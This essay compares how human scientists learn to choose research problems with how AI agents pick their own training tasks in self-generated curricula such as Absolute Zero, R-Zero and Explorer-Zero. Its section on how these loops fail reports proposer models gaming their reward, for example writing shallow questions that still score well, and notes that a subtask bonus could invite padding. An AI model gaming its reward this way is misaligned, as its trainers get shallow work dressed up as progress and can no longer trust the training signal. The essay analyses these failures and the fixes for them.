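# How human scientists learn to choose problems and what self-directed agents lack

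## What it means to choose a research problem well

Problem choice is deciding which research question to work on and whether to continue with it. Scientists do it when they start a doctorate, when they apply for a grant, and when an experiment has failed again and they must decide whether to repeat it. Few take a class in it. They learn from the people who train them and from how their own projects turn out, and later from how colleagues respond to the work and how it affects their careers. The same decision now arises for AI systems. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that these systems can carry out much of the research process, from generating an idea to writing the paper. Some also pick their own questions.

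In the 1990s Beth Agresta, a doctoral student in Carol Carter's laboratory at Stony Brook University, was searching for cell proteins that bind to Gag, the main structural protein of HIV. She found two. The protein database had an entry for one, cyclophilin, but nothing for the other, Tsg101. In Carter and Kutluay's *Interview with a Retrovirologist* (2021), Carter recalls that Agresta asked herself whether she wanted to write a thesis on a protein nobody knew anything about or on the known one, where she could relate her findings to other people's. She decided by thinking about where she wanted to be in ten years. Carter does not say which protein Agresta chose, but the two later published a paper on cyclophilin, *Cyclophilin A-induced alterations of human immunodeficiency virus type 1 CA protein* (1997). Tsg101 turned out to be a factor that HIV uses to get new virus particles out of the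 cell, as Strickland, Nyenhuis and colleagues recount in *Novel Tsg101 Binding Partners Regulate Viral L Domain Trafficking* (2021).

If she did take the safe protein, that isn't clearly a missed chance. The database held nothing on Tsg101 when she had to decide, and a student who works on an unknown protein may never complete a thesis. How a problem turns out doesn't reliably show whether it was chosen well, which is a large part of why people find the skill hard to learn.

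### Alon's two axes

The standard picture of choosing a research problem comes from *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009), a three-page essay by Uri Alon, a biologist at the Weizmann Institute. Alon compares problems on two axes, feasibility and interest. Feasibility is how easy a problem is, measured, for example, by the expected time to finish it. It depends on the researcher's skills and the laboratory's equipment, so the same problem can be more feasible for one person than for another. Interest is how much the project is expected to add to what people know. Alon thinks many current research projects are easy but not very interesting, and many others are hard but also not very interesting, partly because scientists assume that hard problems are good ones.

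The diagram can be used to rule out any problem that another problem beats on both axes. The problems that remain form what optimization theory calls the Pareto front. Agresta's two proteins would both remain, because cyclophilin was the more feasible topic and Tsg101 was likely to yield more new knowledge. To choose between them, she had to decide how much extra knowledge would justify another year of work, which the diagram does not show.

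Alon argues that the balance between ease and interest should depend on career stage. A beginning student should take an easy problem, because quick positive feedback builds confidence, and can choose a more interesting one next. Postdoctoral researchers have little time and need problems that are both feasible and interesting. New heads of laboratories, who must choose a field for at least ten years and train students in it, may want a grand challenge that they can split into smaller projects.

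Carol Greider's doctorate at Berkeley followed roughly that order. She told Big Think that she first did a smaller project in Elizabeth Blackburn's laboratory, then took the one she found most exciting, which was to search for an enzyme that lengthens telomeres, the protective caps at the ends of chromosomes. Blackburn suspected that the enzyme existed, but nobody had detected it. Rockefeller University's profile *Carol Greider* calls this an especially bold move for a student, who might have wanted a safe project. Greider found the enzyme, telomerase, and shared the 2009 Nobel Prize with Blackburn and Jack Szostak.

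Blackburn has since told an audience to look for doctoral students who want the most interesting project in the laboratory "even though it might not be one that generates results", according to Scientific American's *Laureate Says Big Answers May Lie in Accidental Lab Results*. This is in tension with Alon's advice to start beginners on something easy. Blackburn's advice also draws on a successful case. She showed a slide of Greider in the laboratory as she gave it, and students who chose equally interesting projects but found nothing are not used as examples.

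A further difficulty with the interest axis is that Alon describes interest in two ways. He first defines it as an increase in verifiable knowledge, which seems like something colleagues could agree on, and then calls it subjective and personal. He describes a loud voice that comes from conferences and departments, and a faint inner voice that reflects what the scientist finds interesting for its own sake. He wants scientists to listen to the inner voice, and his test is to ask which problem you would work on if you were the only person on earth. He says this leads to better science, based on experience rather than data. Motivation surely helps over a project of several years, but a researcher can be fascinated by a question whose answer adds very little knowledge, and the inner voice alone would not reveal that.

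In his most quoted remark, Alon writes that the subject of choosing problems "is not usually discussed explicitly within our profession", so students must work it out for themselves and by watching their teachers. They may fall back on substitutes, such as choosing whatever will get into a valued journal and lead to a job and tenure. Fifteen years later, the Stanford bioengineer Michael Fischbach described a similar situation in Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024), saying that every discipline has people with good taste in problems and that everyone treats this taste as a rare trait. Fischbach and his late mentor, Christopher Walsh, built a course on the assumption that it can be taught. Students in the course spend months choosing a problem, much as Alon has newcomers wait three months before committing. Fischbach reports that students value the slow pace, but this doesn't show that they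 go on to choose better problems.

### Solvable, worth solving, worth continuing

Choosing a research problem well involves judging whether anyone can solve it, whether the answer matters, and when to stop working on it. Alon's diagram has an axis for each of the first two judgments but none for the third. In conversation, people tend to combine all three when they call a project "good", but a scientist can get any one of them wrong while getting the others right.

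Carter once spent a sabbatical year learning techniques for work on SV40, a tumour virus, then went to a meeting on it and found some five hundred people already studying it. The problems were solvable and plenty of people cared about the answers, but she doubted that the field needed her. She moved to HIV, where in the early days almost any question was important. Whether an answer matters therefore depends partly on who else is about to find it. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle*, which draws on the sociology of science, describes a trade-off between small niches, where it is easier to be first, and crowded fields, where there are more peers to recognise the achievement.

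Knowing when to stop is harder, because months without a result can mean either that a line of research will never produce anything useful or that it is succeeding slowly. Carter says her biggest mistake was spending a couple of years trying to turn the Ty retrotransposon, a mobile piece of yeast DNA, into a yeast model for studying HIV. The idea seemed so obviously good that she could have asked why nobody had already published it. Often, she says, the reason is that such an idea is a "rabbit hole".

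Greider's Nobel lecture, *Telomerase discovery* (2009), describes her first seven months of work on telomerase. In May 1984 she took a piece of DNA with a telomere sequence at only one end and put it into an extract from *Tetrahymena*, a pond organism with about 40,000 telomeres. If the enzyme existed, the telomere end should have taken up more of a radioactive label, but both ends took up the same amount. Greider and Blackburn worked out that ordinary repair enzymes were probably labelling both ends, so they stopped measuring label and looked for growth in length. They spent more months studying gels without ever being quite convinced. In December Greider replaced the long piece of DNA with a short synthetic one. On Christmas Day her film showed a ladder of bands, each six DNA units longer than the one below.

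On Christmas Eve, Greider's project had much the same record as Carter's yeast model would have had at seven months. Her early failure had an identifiable cause in the method and so did not refute the hypothesis, but someone absorbed in a fruitless project can usually name a flaw in the method too. She had to judge whether the failures were evidence against the enzyme or only against her way of looking for it, without knowing that the enzyme existed.

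In the second half of his essay, Alon writes that most projects enter a phase he calls "the cloud", when experiments stop working and every assumption seems wrong. A researcher who set out for answer B may notice another problem there, C, and if C is both more interesting and more feasible, it makes sense to pursue it instead. Leaving one research direction for another in this way is called a pivot. On this view, the decision to stop a project depends on how it compares with the alternatives. A stalled project may still be the best use of the next six months if nothing better is in sight, and even a project that is going well may be worth leaving if a better one is available.

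All these judgments depend on research taste, the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are known. Once Greider's film was dry, it took no taste to see that the enzyme had been worth looking for. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, uses the term in nearly this sense, while Zhong and colleagues extend it to choosing what to read and which methods to try. Researchers often test a direction with small, cheap experiments, and Kanke adds that such a test wastes money if anyone could have guessed its result or if its designer has badly misjudged what it will show. Taste in this sense is partly forecasting, and people get better at forecasting when they find out how accurate their forecasts were.

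### What corrects a bad choice

A correction mechanism is any process that shows a researcher whether a choice of problem was good or bad and changes their later choices. A rejection letter does not count if its recipient goes on choosing problems exactly as before.

The most obvious way to learn to choose problems is from finished projects, but a scientist finishes too few of them. A doctorate can take up to seven years, according to *Ten Simple Rules for Graduate Students*, and Alon observes that a typical project takes years even when it looks doable in months. A scientist who learned only from completed projects might have one or two examples by the end of a doctorate and perhaps ten by the middle of a career. Other people's judgment can provide some of the missing feedback. In *Research Taste Exercises*, the AI researcher Chris Olah suggests listing research ideas and having a respected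 mentor rate each one. Olah says this feedback is generally worse than what you learn by carrying out the idea, but you can get orders of magnitude more of it.

Four properties are enough to compare one mechanism with another: who sends the signal, what it is about, how long it takes to arrive, and what happens if it is ignored. In Greider's case, the signals differed widely. Her own gels showed within days or weeks whether a particular assay worked, and had she ignored them she might have announced an enzyme that wasn't there. The response of other biologists took years. She and Blackburn published in *Cell* in December 1985, and most scientists took no notice, partly because the work was on what she calls "a funny little organism", according to the Lasker Foundation. They began to pay attention when other researchers showed that yeast and human chromosomes carry telomeres too. Career rewards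 arrived at other times, with an offer of her own laboratory in 1987 and the Nobel Prize 24 years after the paper. In early 1986, then, her experiments supported her choice of problem but her field's silence counted against it, and a student who gave more weight to the silence would have dropped telomerase.

Human scientists learn problem choice through five main mechanisms. The delays here are rough and vary between fields.

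| Mechanism | Who sends the signal | What it is about | How long it takes | What it costs to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor's example | A senior scientist, often without meaning to | What good problems and good work look like in general | Months or years of watching | Little at the time |
| Supervisor's intervention | The person responsible for the project | Whether to start, change or drop this project | Days to weeks | A great deal, since the supervisor usually controls money and support |
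| Own results | The experiments | Whether the problem yields to this method | Days for one experiment, years for a project | The researcher's own time, or a false finding |
| Community response | Reviewers, readers and rivals | Whether the answer matters to anyone else | Months to years | Work that nobody publishes or uses |
| Career consequences | Employers, funders and prize committees | A whole record, seldom a single choice | Years to decades | A grant or a job |

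Experiments can show fairly soon that a method fails, but they provide almost no evidence of whether success would matter. That evidence comes mainly from the research community, and it comes late. A supervisor can give an opinion on a problem's importance the same afternoon, and this may be the most useful signal a student gets. But the opinion is a forecast, and it reflects whatever mistakes the supervisor picked up while learning to judge importance.

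A self-directed agent is an AI system that chooses research questions or tasks for itself and then works on them. Some systems also train on a self-generated curriculum, a sequence of tasks that the system invents and adjusts as it improves, typically with one role proposing tasks and another attempting them. Companies have so far been slower to let agents choose research problems than to let them work on problems. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment by the evaluation organisation METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas. Where agents do choose, their designers have begun to worry about taste. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), on a system called Station, includes a reflection exercise in which an agent is asked whether it has any distinct taste or simply follows the leaderboard and the other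 agents. The agent then adopts a guiding idea modelled on a leading researcher's, and is supposed to keep it after the next failed experiment. This gives the agent a preference and some stubbornness. Greider had both, and so, presumably, did Carter during the two years in yeast. But the exercise by itself gives the agent no way to find out whether its preference is a good one, which human scientists learn through the five mechanisms. Which of the five does a self-directed agent have in working form, and are there any it is better off without?

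## How an AI agent sets its own research tasks

Some AI systems already choose their own tasks thousands of times during training. In this self-generated curriculum, a proposer invents each task, a solver attempts it several times, and the results change what both do next. Most of the tasks so far have been programming puzzles, mathematics questions and errands in simulated apps, and choosing these is very different from choosing a thesis topic. But the rule for choosing tasks has stayed much the same as they have moved towards research, and it is easiest to see in the puzzles.

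### One round of the loop

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single language model both set and solve tasks, and used a Python interpreter to check its work. Each task consists of a short program, an input, and the output the program returns for that input. The solver sees part of the task and has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

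At the start of each round, the proposer is given six of its own earlier tasks and instructed to write something different. For the first two kinds of task, it writes a program and an input, and Python runs them to get the output, so the proposer doesn't have to work out the answer. Python also filters out programs that crash, use a package on a forbidden list, or return a different output on a second run.

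The solver then makes eight attempts, and Python marks each one right or wrong. The share that succeed is an estimate of the true solve rate. If the true rate is 50%, exactly four of the eight attempts will succeed only about 27% of the time.

Both roles learn by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with high scores become more likely. The solver's score depends on whether its answer was correct. The proposer's score is a learnability reward, which is positive only for tasks the solver sometimes completes and sometimes fails. Valid tasks go into a store regardless of their reward, and the next round draws its examples from there.

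Tasks get harder as the solver improves, because proposing a kind of puzzle it always solves earns no reward. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, measured this effect in a similar loop that trains two separate models on mathematics questions. A copy of the solver saved after the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's, using GPT-4o's answers as the reference.

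### Two learnability rewards

A solver learns little from a task that it always or never completes. In GRPO, the training method behind many of these systems, the solver learns by comparing the scores of its attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from them if the scores are all equal. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that all G attempts get the same score as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the solver's solve rate. With eight attempts, that probability is under 1% when p is one half and about 34% when p is one eighth.

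Zhao and colleagues reward the proposer with 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, or with zero if the solver always or never succeeds. This formula favours the hardest tasks that the solver can sometimes complete, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. One success in eight attempts earns 0.875, while four earn 0.5. A later system, *More* (2026), uses the same rule and also gives the solver eight attempts.

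Huang and colleagues use 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which peaks at p = 0.5 and falls linearly on either side. They argue that the distance between the solver and an optimal one is at least proportional to p(1 − p), which is also largest at p = 0.5. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the distance itself need not peak where its lower bound does.

In R-Zero, however, p is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer, not the true solve rate. The questions come without an answer key, so the solver answers each one ten times and the system treats the most common answer as correct. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), which presents a system built on R-Zero, more accurately calls p a vote share. At least one answer always matches the most common one, so p cannot be zero. A question that the solver gets wrong every time can even earn the full reward if half of the wrong answers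 agree.

The table shows this calculation for eight attempts, before any penalties. The fourth column applies Huang and colleagues' formula to the true solve rate, as Explorer-Zero does. The last column gives the range that R-Zero's majority vote could produce.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Solve rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero formula, true solve rate | R-Zero formula, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
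| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using true solve rates, Absolute Zero's proposer earns the most from the task that the solver completes twice, while the other formula gives its highest reward to the task completed four times. The majority vote matters most in the top row, where all eight answers are wrong. If all eight agree, the question looks trivial and earns 0, but if four agree and the rest are scattered, it looks ideally difficult and earns 1.

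### What the solve rate leaves out

Suppose that a proposer writes two tasks, each with a program that can check an answer. One is to find a counterexample to a conjecture that has been open for decades. The other is a textbook exercise with the constants changed. The solver succeeds at each task in four of eight attempts, so both tasks earn 0.5 under Absolute Zero's rule and 1 under R-Zero's. The first result would be worth publishing and the second would be useless, but they earn the same reward because both rules depend only on the solve rate. Some other training methods use citation counts as a stand-in for importance. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) similarly objects that R-Zero's reward measures only how confused the solver is.

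The problem gets worse when the proposer repeats a task. Once the solver has refuted the conjecture, a second request for a counterexample is worth very little to mathematicians, but the proposer can keep earning the same reward for it until the solver's success rate changes.

Absolute Zero only sets tasks whose answers it already has, so it could not set the first task, which asks for an input that refutes a conjecture. The proposer would have to supply such an input itself so that Python could record the output.

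Of Alon's two axes, feasibility and interest, a learnability reward measures only feasibility. It does so unusually well because an agent can attempt a task eight times before deciding whether to pursue it, which a doctoral student cannot do with a project.

The nearest thing to an interest term comes from robotics. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), Zhang, Ge and colleagues have an agent choose its practice tasks by multiplying a learnability term by a novelty term. The learnability term is 4r(1 − r), where r is the agent's average past success with the skills the task needs, so the agent can score a task before trying it. The novelty term shrinks each time the agent repeats a pairing of object and skill. This measures novelty against one robot's history, so a task that every other robot has mastered still counts as new. A scientist who finds a problem that is new only to them usually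 has reason to read more.

Training the proposer, rather than simply asking it for tasks, seems to help, but a good part of the benefit comes from having plenty of checkable practice. Zhao and colleagues' base model averaged 39.8 on coding and mathematics benchmarks. Training both the proposer and the solver raised this to 46.8, while training only the solver raised it to 45.4, so practice on self-written tasks supplied 5.6 of the 7 points. In R-Zero, training the proposer accounted for about two thirds of the mathematics gain in a model with 4 billion parameters and about one third in a model with 8 billion.

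### From puzzles towards research

Research takes many steps, while a programming puzzle needs only one answer, and it is often unclear at the start of research what can be done. As the tasks have become longer, the main difficulty has been finding something to check them against.

*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tries out a set of software tools and then writes a task for itself. Each task includes an instruction, a program the agent writes to test whether the job is done, an example solution, and examples of failure. The task is discarded unless the test accepts the solution and rejects the failures. Training on the remaining tasks doubled a small model's average success rate on two tool-use benchmarks. The examples guard against a broken test, but an agent that has misunderstood the job could presumably make the same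 mistake in both the solution and the test.

In Explorer-Zero, the check comes from the environment. The proposer first explores an environment, such as a simulated household or a set of simulated apps. It then declares a task and carries it out, marking subtasks as it completes them. The system saves the state of the environment at each of these points. The solver starts from the same initial state, sees only the task description, and succeeds if it reaches the saved final state. If it fails, it still earns credit for the subtasks whose saved states it reached, so eight failed attempts can receive different scores.

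Liu and colleagues measured how much exploration and subtasks each contributed. On ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science, a solver trained by a proposer that wrote tasks without exploring had a 4.8% success rate. Adding exploration raised this to 24.7%, and adding subtasks raised it to 42.9%. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, their larger model completed 59.67% of tasks, compared with 62.65% for a model trained on human-written tasks. During training, the proposer's exploration turns fell by about half, while its declared subtasks rose from 0.8 to 2.3 per task. The proposer earns a bonus for each subtask, so the increase could have been padding, but a larger share of its actions contributed to the final task than in a version without subtasks.

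The proposer has already completed every task it sets, so the solver never receives an impossible one. It never has to search for something that might not exist, as Greider did when she looked for telomerase, and so it gets no practice in deciding when to give up.

The tasks in *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), by Cai, Saeidi and Behl, are closer to a researcher's everyday work. GPT-5 picks a topic in machine learning, finds a real dataset, and writes a basic solution for an agent to improve, along with a script that checks the improvements by scoring them. GPT-5 writes the tasks for smaller models and is not trained to write better ones, so the system is not a full self-training loop. On 195 of the 555 tasks that passed the filters, GPT-5 itself never beat the basic solution in up to 256 attempts. Some of these may be hard problems, and others may be dead ends that will never give a useful result.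 A learnability reward would give both kinds zero.

Some tasks have no answer that a script could score. *SCOPE* (2026) includes an example based on a document about the SS El Faro, a cargo ship that sank in a hurricane in 2015. In the first round, the proposer generated questions about which hurricane it was and how many of the crew died. By the third round, it generated a question about whether the loss was an unavoidable accident or a preventable failure. The later question is much more like a research question, and either answer is defensible.

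For questions of this kind, *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (Piao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third role, a judge. The solver searches the web and writes a report with references. The judge compares several reports on the same question, writes short criteria for a good report, called rubrics, and marks each report against them. It also summarises the solver's common weaknesses, and the proposer uses this summary to search for material and write harder questions. For each criterion, the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's average mark, or zero if no report meets the criterion. Absolute Zero uses the same formula, but it scores the solver on whether its answers are correct instead of using a judge's marks.

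Here, a language model judges the reports. Its criteria change during training, but the judge stays fixed to save computing time. Piao and colleagues report that scores on the invented questions stayed level during training while scores on questions from an existing dataset rose, which suggests that the invented questions became harder at about the rate the solver improved. Their 8-billion-parameter model outperformed open models with up to 32 billion parameters on three benchmarks of long research reports. The judge assesses whether a report answers its question well, but the proposer's reward has no separate term for whether the question was worth researching.

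### How the loops fail

If one kind of question earns a proposer high rewards, training encourages it to keep producing that kind. Piao and colleagues found that their generated questions clustered on a single topic, so they gave the proposer a different combination of earlier questions for each group of new ones. Huang and colleagues group similar questions within each batch and subtract from each question's reward the fraction of the batch that its group makes up. If a quarter of the batch are near-copies of one another, a reward of 1 for any of them falls to 0.75. Without this penalty, their model's average mathematics score dropped from 49.07 to 45.76. However, the method measures similarity by overlap in wording, so it would miss the same idea in different words. Absolute Zero relies on showing the proposer its past tasks, and removing them lowered the overall score by 3 points.

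Other systems use human data to keep the questions from drifting. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the proposer up to five real examples at a time, and sometimes shows none so that it has room to explore. *D²Evo* (2026) bases each new question on a real one that is moderately difficult for the current solver, because an unguided proposer can drift towards trivial or unsolvable questions.

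Invalid tasks are common. In ML-AutoResearch, 86 of 1,000 topics had no suitable dataset, and another 359 never became a working task despite repeated debugging. Filters can catch a script that crashes, but they have more trouble with a task that runs and has the wrong answer attached. This happens in R-Zero, where the solver trains on its own majority answers. As the questions got harder, the share of these answers that GPT-4o marked correct fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third, so the solver increasingly trained on its own mistakes.

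Performance eventually fell. The model with 4 billion parameters improved for three rounds and then lost 2.5 points in the fourth, while the smallest model peaked after the first. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong answers fully explain this. In a separate count, with Gemini marking the answers, the smallest model began to decline after a round in which about 71% were right, while the larger one was still improving with 49% right. They suspect that a model trained only on its own output loses variety and amplifies its own biases. When they used one model for both roles, it peaked after a single round. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but it uses Python to determine which answers are right.

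Several methods try to make the answers more reliable. R-Zero trains only on questions where between three and seven of the solver's ten answers agree, which removes some badly posed questions along with the easy ones. *Tool-R0* (2026) keeps a task only if the solver's answers agree with the proposer's. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the proposer for disagreement among several solvers rather than for one solver's uncertainty. Agreement between models is not evidence that an answer is correct if they all learned the same error.

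Proposers can also take shortcuts. In *SearchMaster*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that proposers would browse several documents and then write a question that could be answered from just one of them. The solve rate doesn't reveal this, because a solver can fail half the time on a shallow question too. They now require the proposer to build a chain of evidence across documents, and they discard any question that a frozen copy of the model can answer without searching. Among tasks that the solver sometimes completes, the reward depends on the fewest distinct searches in any successful attempt. A task solved in four of eight attempts would therefore earn 0.36 if two searches were enough, and 1 if every success took ten or more. Tan and colleagues also penalise opening document after document with little searching in between. Average accuracy on six search benchmarks rose from 38% to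 52% with the smaller of their two models. The depth reward measures how much searching a question takes, so a pointless question can still score well.

In all these systems, people chose the field in advance, by setting up a Python interpreter or telling the proposer to write competition mathematics. Within that field, the loop gives the agent the following signals within a round or so of training, far sooner than scientists get most of theirs.

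- Whether a task is valid: from a Python interpreter, fixed rules, or a frozen copy of the model.
- How often the solver succeeds: from its own attempts, marked by running code or by comparing states of the environment.
- How far the solver's answers agree: from the solver alone, in systems with no answer key.
- How much of a task the solver completed: from the states that the proposer saved along the way.
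- How good a report is: from a judge model and the criteria it writes.
- How much a task resembles others: from the system's own earlier or simultaneous tasks.
- What a reasonable question looks like: from human-written examples, in the systems that use them.

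## How the skill grows during research training

Undergraduate scientists, like the solvers in a self-generated curriculum, mostly practise on tasks that someone else already knows how to complete. Sara Delamont and Paul Atkinson, who studied doctoral students in laboratory and field sciences, reported in 2001 that teachers stage undergraduate experiments so that they work, and that doctoral students then have to learn to cope with failed experiments. In a related chapter, mainly on biochemistry, Delamont, Atkinson and Parry say they took up the subject because ethnographers had written so little about how people become scientists.

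If an experiment goes wrong in a practical class, the student has almost certainly made a mistake, because the same experiment worked for last year's class. In a doctorate, the student may have made a mistake, but the method may also be unsuitable, or the effect may not exist. A student who has only experienced practical classes may spend months repeating the experiment more carefully when it would be more sensible to change the question.

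Price, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering*, make a similar complaint about textbook problems. In one of their examples, from a standard cell biology textbook, students have to work out how patterns of gene activity could reveal which tissue a cancer came from. They must decide which biological ideas apply, but the textbook writers have already picked out the important features and made sure there is an answer. Working scientists often have to find out whether a problem has a solution.

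### What experts decide

Price and colleagues wanted to list all the decisions that go into solving a real problem. They drafted the list from 22 informal interviews, then had 31 scientists, engineers and physicians each choose a problem they had solved at work and go through it step by step. In all, 52 people took part, one of them in both rounds. The researchers marked every decision that an interviewee described or must have made to act as they did. Merging overlapping decisions cut the list from 42 to 29. All 29 had turned up by the fifth of the longer interviews, and an average interview contained 85% of them.

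Three of the 29 decisions are about choosing a problem: what is important in the field, whether the opportunity suits the solver's expertise, and what goals and constraints a solution has to meet. An earth scientist made all three when she decided to map and date the earliest volcanic rocks associated with what is now Yellowstone. She described the goal, explained why the project suited her group, and took it on partly because of the role such eruptions play in major extinctions.

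The problem's importance came up in 61% of the 31 interviews, its fit with the interviewee's expertise in 77%, and whether it was solvable and worth pursuing given the risks in 74%. Every interviewee described a specific plan for getting information. Someone else had often chosen the engineers' problems, and physicians rarely need to ask whether treating a sick patient is important, so these figures don't necessarily mean that experts think harder about planning than about importance.

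A more serious limitation is that Price and colleagues recorded which decisions people made, but not how or how well they made them. They also asked only about problems that the experts had eventually solved. The interviewees described plenty of failed approaches. One biologist, for example, switched to a different strain of the organism under study because the original kept crawling off the plate. But the study left out abandoned projects, which would be better evidence about when to stop.

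How the experts made decisions varied greatly between fields and individuals, but early in the work each of them adopted what Price and colleagues call a predictive framework, a simplified mental model of a problem's main features and how they affect one another. An ecologist studying changes in migration used a framework that linked environmental conditions and genetic differences between species to the species' movements. It helped her choose which datasets to include and interpret the results. Experts run such a model in their heads to predict what they will observe, then compare the prediction with what happens.

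This partly explains research taste, since a researcher with a good model can guess an experiment's result before running it. However, the ecologist's framework was a model of migrating animals. It could help her judge whether a study would work, which Alon calls feasibility, but she would also need a model of her field to judge whether other ecologists would care about the answer.

There is less evidence about what beginners do differently. *Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning* lists recognising that a problem exists and defining it as separate mental processes. A doctor might notice that patients who seem to have colds also have symptoms that no known illness explains. Tests that supply the problem don't measure this ability to recognise one. In *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations*, experts studied the context of each task carefully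 while most novices skimmed it, but the researchers had written the tasks.

Price and colleagues also gave people a realistic situation from their own discipline and had them make decisions from the list. Experienced practitioners gave very consistent answers, while students' answers varied widely. The researchers report that the decisions students had practised making seemed to matter, rather than the material they had covered. These results were preliminary and reported without figures. If they hold up, a student who has never had to choose a problem won't become good at it by taking more courses.

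### Postdocs and research skill

Students get most of their practice in the laboratory, and someone other than their supervisor may provide it. In *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*, Feldon, Litson and colleagues followed 336 biology students at 53 American universities who began their doctorates in 2014. Each year for four years, the students submitted something they had written alone, such as a draft paper or a dissertation proposal, and two raters scored it blind on twelve research skills.

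About 35% of the students improved steadily. Another 13% got worse before getting better, and slightly more than half stayed level or declined. Variation in the kind of document may account for some of the declines, but these are still surprisingly poor results for four years of full-time training.

Feldon and colleagues then looked for features of a student's laboratory that predicted improvement. The best predictor of steady improvement was having postdocs who took part in laboratory discussions. Students in such laboratories had 4.2 times the odds of improving steadily (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 11.1). Neither the supervisor's activities in the laboratory nor the students' reports of how well faculty mentored them predicted improvement.

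An odds ratio of 4.2 usually means a smaller difference than "over four times as likely to improve", which is how Feldon and colleagues describe these students. If 20% of the students without active postdocs had improved steadily, that ratio would mean that about 51% of those with active postdocs did, roughly two and a half times the share.

This result calls for caution because the researchers tested 78 possible predictors and lacked scores for 31% of students in the first year and up to 57% in the fourth. The significant predictors also changed from year to year. Between the second and third years, it helped to have senior students who engaged with the research literature, and between the third and fourth, it helped to have senior students and postdocs who joined in discussions. Selection could also explain the result, if stronger students join laboratories where people talk more. But having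 postdocs in the laboratory did not predict anything by itself, so the result isn't explained simply by some laboratories being large enough to employ them.

The finding about supervisors is harder to interpret. If nearly all the students reported that their supervisor joined the discussions, the survey could hardly have detected an effect of the supervisor's presence. It also recorded only whether a supervisor took part in an activity, not how good the supervisor's contribution was.

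The study fits what students say about where they learn. In *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities in the United Kingdom and the United States*, 26 of 32 interviewees got the technical knowledge for their experiments mainly from postdocs or more senior students. Feldon and colleagues interviewed 82 of their own participants. Eighteen described hands-on instruction from postdocs, and 13 said postdocs showed them what an academic career might look like.

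None of the twelve skills was quite problem choice. They included forming testable hypotheses, designing experiments, using controls, analysing data and identifying limitations. The closest were setting a study in context and discussing the implications of its findings, since both let a student explain why a question matters. But a student could get full marks on all twelve for a well-designed study of a question that nobody needs answered. One of the 78 possible causes of improvement covered in the survey was who in the laboratory helps to identify questions for investigation, but Feldon and colleagues did not report it as a positive predictor.

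Other research on doctoral training has the same gap. *Impact of Ph.D. training* uses a national survey in Japan to cover students' performance, career choice and opinion of their programme. Statistical studies of mentors mostly look at later success. *How does supervisor support shape PhD students' learning experience?* includes choosing a topic among the things supervisors help with, but the usual outcomes are satisfaction, engagement and mental health. A student whose supervisor picks an excellent topic could do well on all these measures without learning how to choose a topic.

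### Finding a programme of one's own

Researchers who want an independent career eventually have to choose their own problems. They need a research programme, a plan that will support several projects over five years or more, rather than a single good question. Among 87 researchers interviewed two to nine years after finishing their doctorates, most of them working in Germany, how they arrived at such a plan depended heavily on their field.

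In plant biology, a research programme usually depends on having something suitable to study, such as a mutant plant, a gene or a class of proteins. Researchers find it by creating large numbers of mutants and screening them for unusual properties. One researcher spent about a year and a half examining plants under a microscope and found some candidates, but could not confirm any in the next generation. Twelve of the plant biologists needed more than three years to develop a programme. Five developed one in the postdoctoral position straight after their doctorate, because their searches happened to succeed early. Another five found theirs during the doctorate by building on material from their group leaders, although this could leave them competing with those leaders. Some leaders resolved the competition by handing over the material and part of their own programme.

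The physicists worked on atomic and molecular optics, where a programme combines a theoretical idea with a design for an apparatus to test it. Building the apparatus takes at least three years, but a researcher can develop the idea by reading and thinking. Most of the physicists who had a programme had developed it soon after their doctorate, typically by combining techniques from their doctoral and postdoctoral laboratories. Failed experiments also helped, because physicists learned from them what an apparatus could and couldn't do. But one postdoc left academic research after the group found it couldn't solve a problem with the mirrors in an experiment. Finding this out had taken a year and a half, and he had nothing to publish.

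Historians of the early modern period had to find a question about a particular region and time that the surviving archives could answer. To become a professor in Germany, they also had to move well away from the region and period of their doctorate. One applicant had only a month or two to write a research proposal and stayed close to the doctoral topic. The reviewers said the time pressure showed, and that a topic so similar to the doctorate would leave the applicant no chance in the German system. Another historian wrote a grant application in six weeks, won the funding, and realised only later that the subject had been "researched to death". This historian needed about a year and a half to find a way out of this problem.

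Choosing a problem therefore takes research of its own, and a young scientist needs time and money to do it. This also makes having a programme a poor measure of skill at choosing problems, since a plant biologist whose screen succeeds in the first year may be no better at it than one whose screen fails. The skill also seems to differ between fields. The physicists had to recognise which theories an apparatus could test, while the historians had to judge how much an archive would support. This agrees with Price and colleagues' finding that experts in different fields face the same decisions but make them in very different ways.

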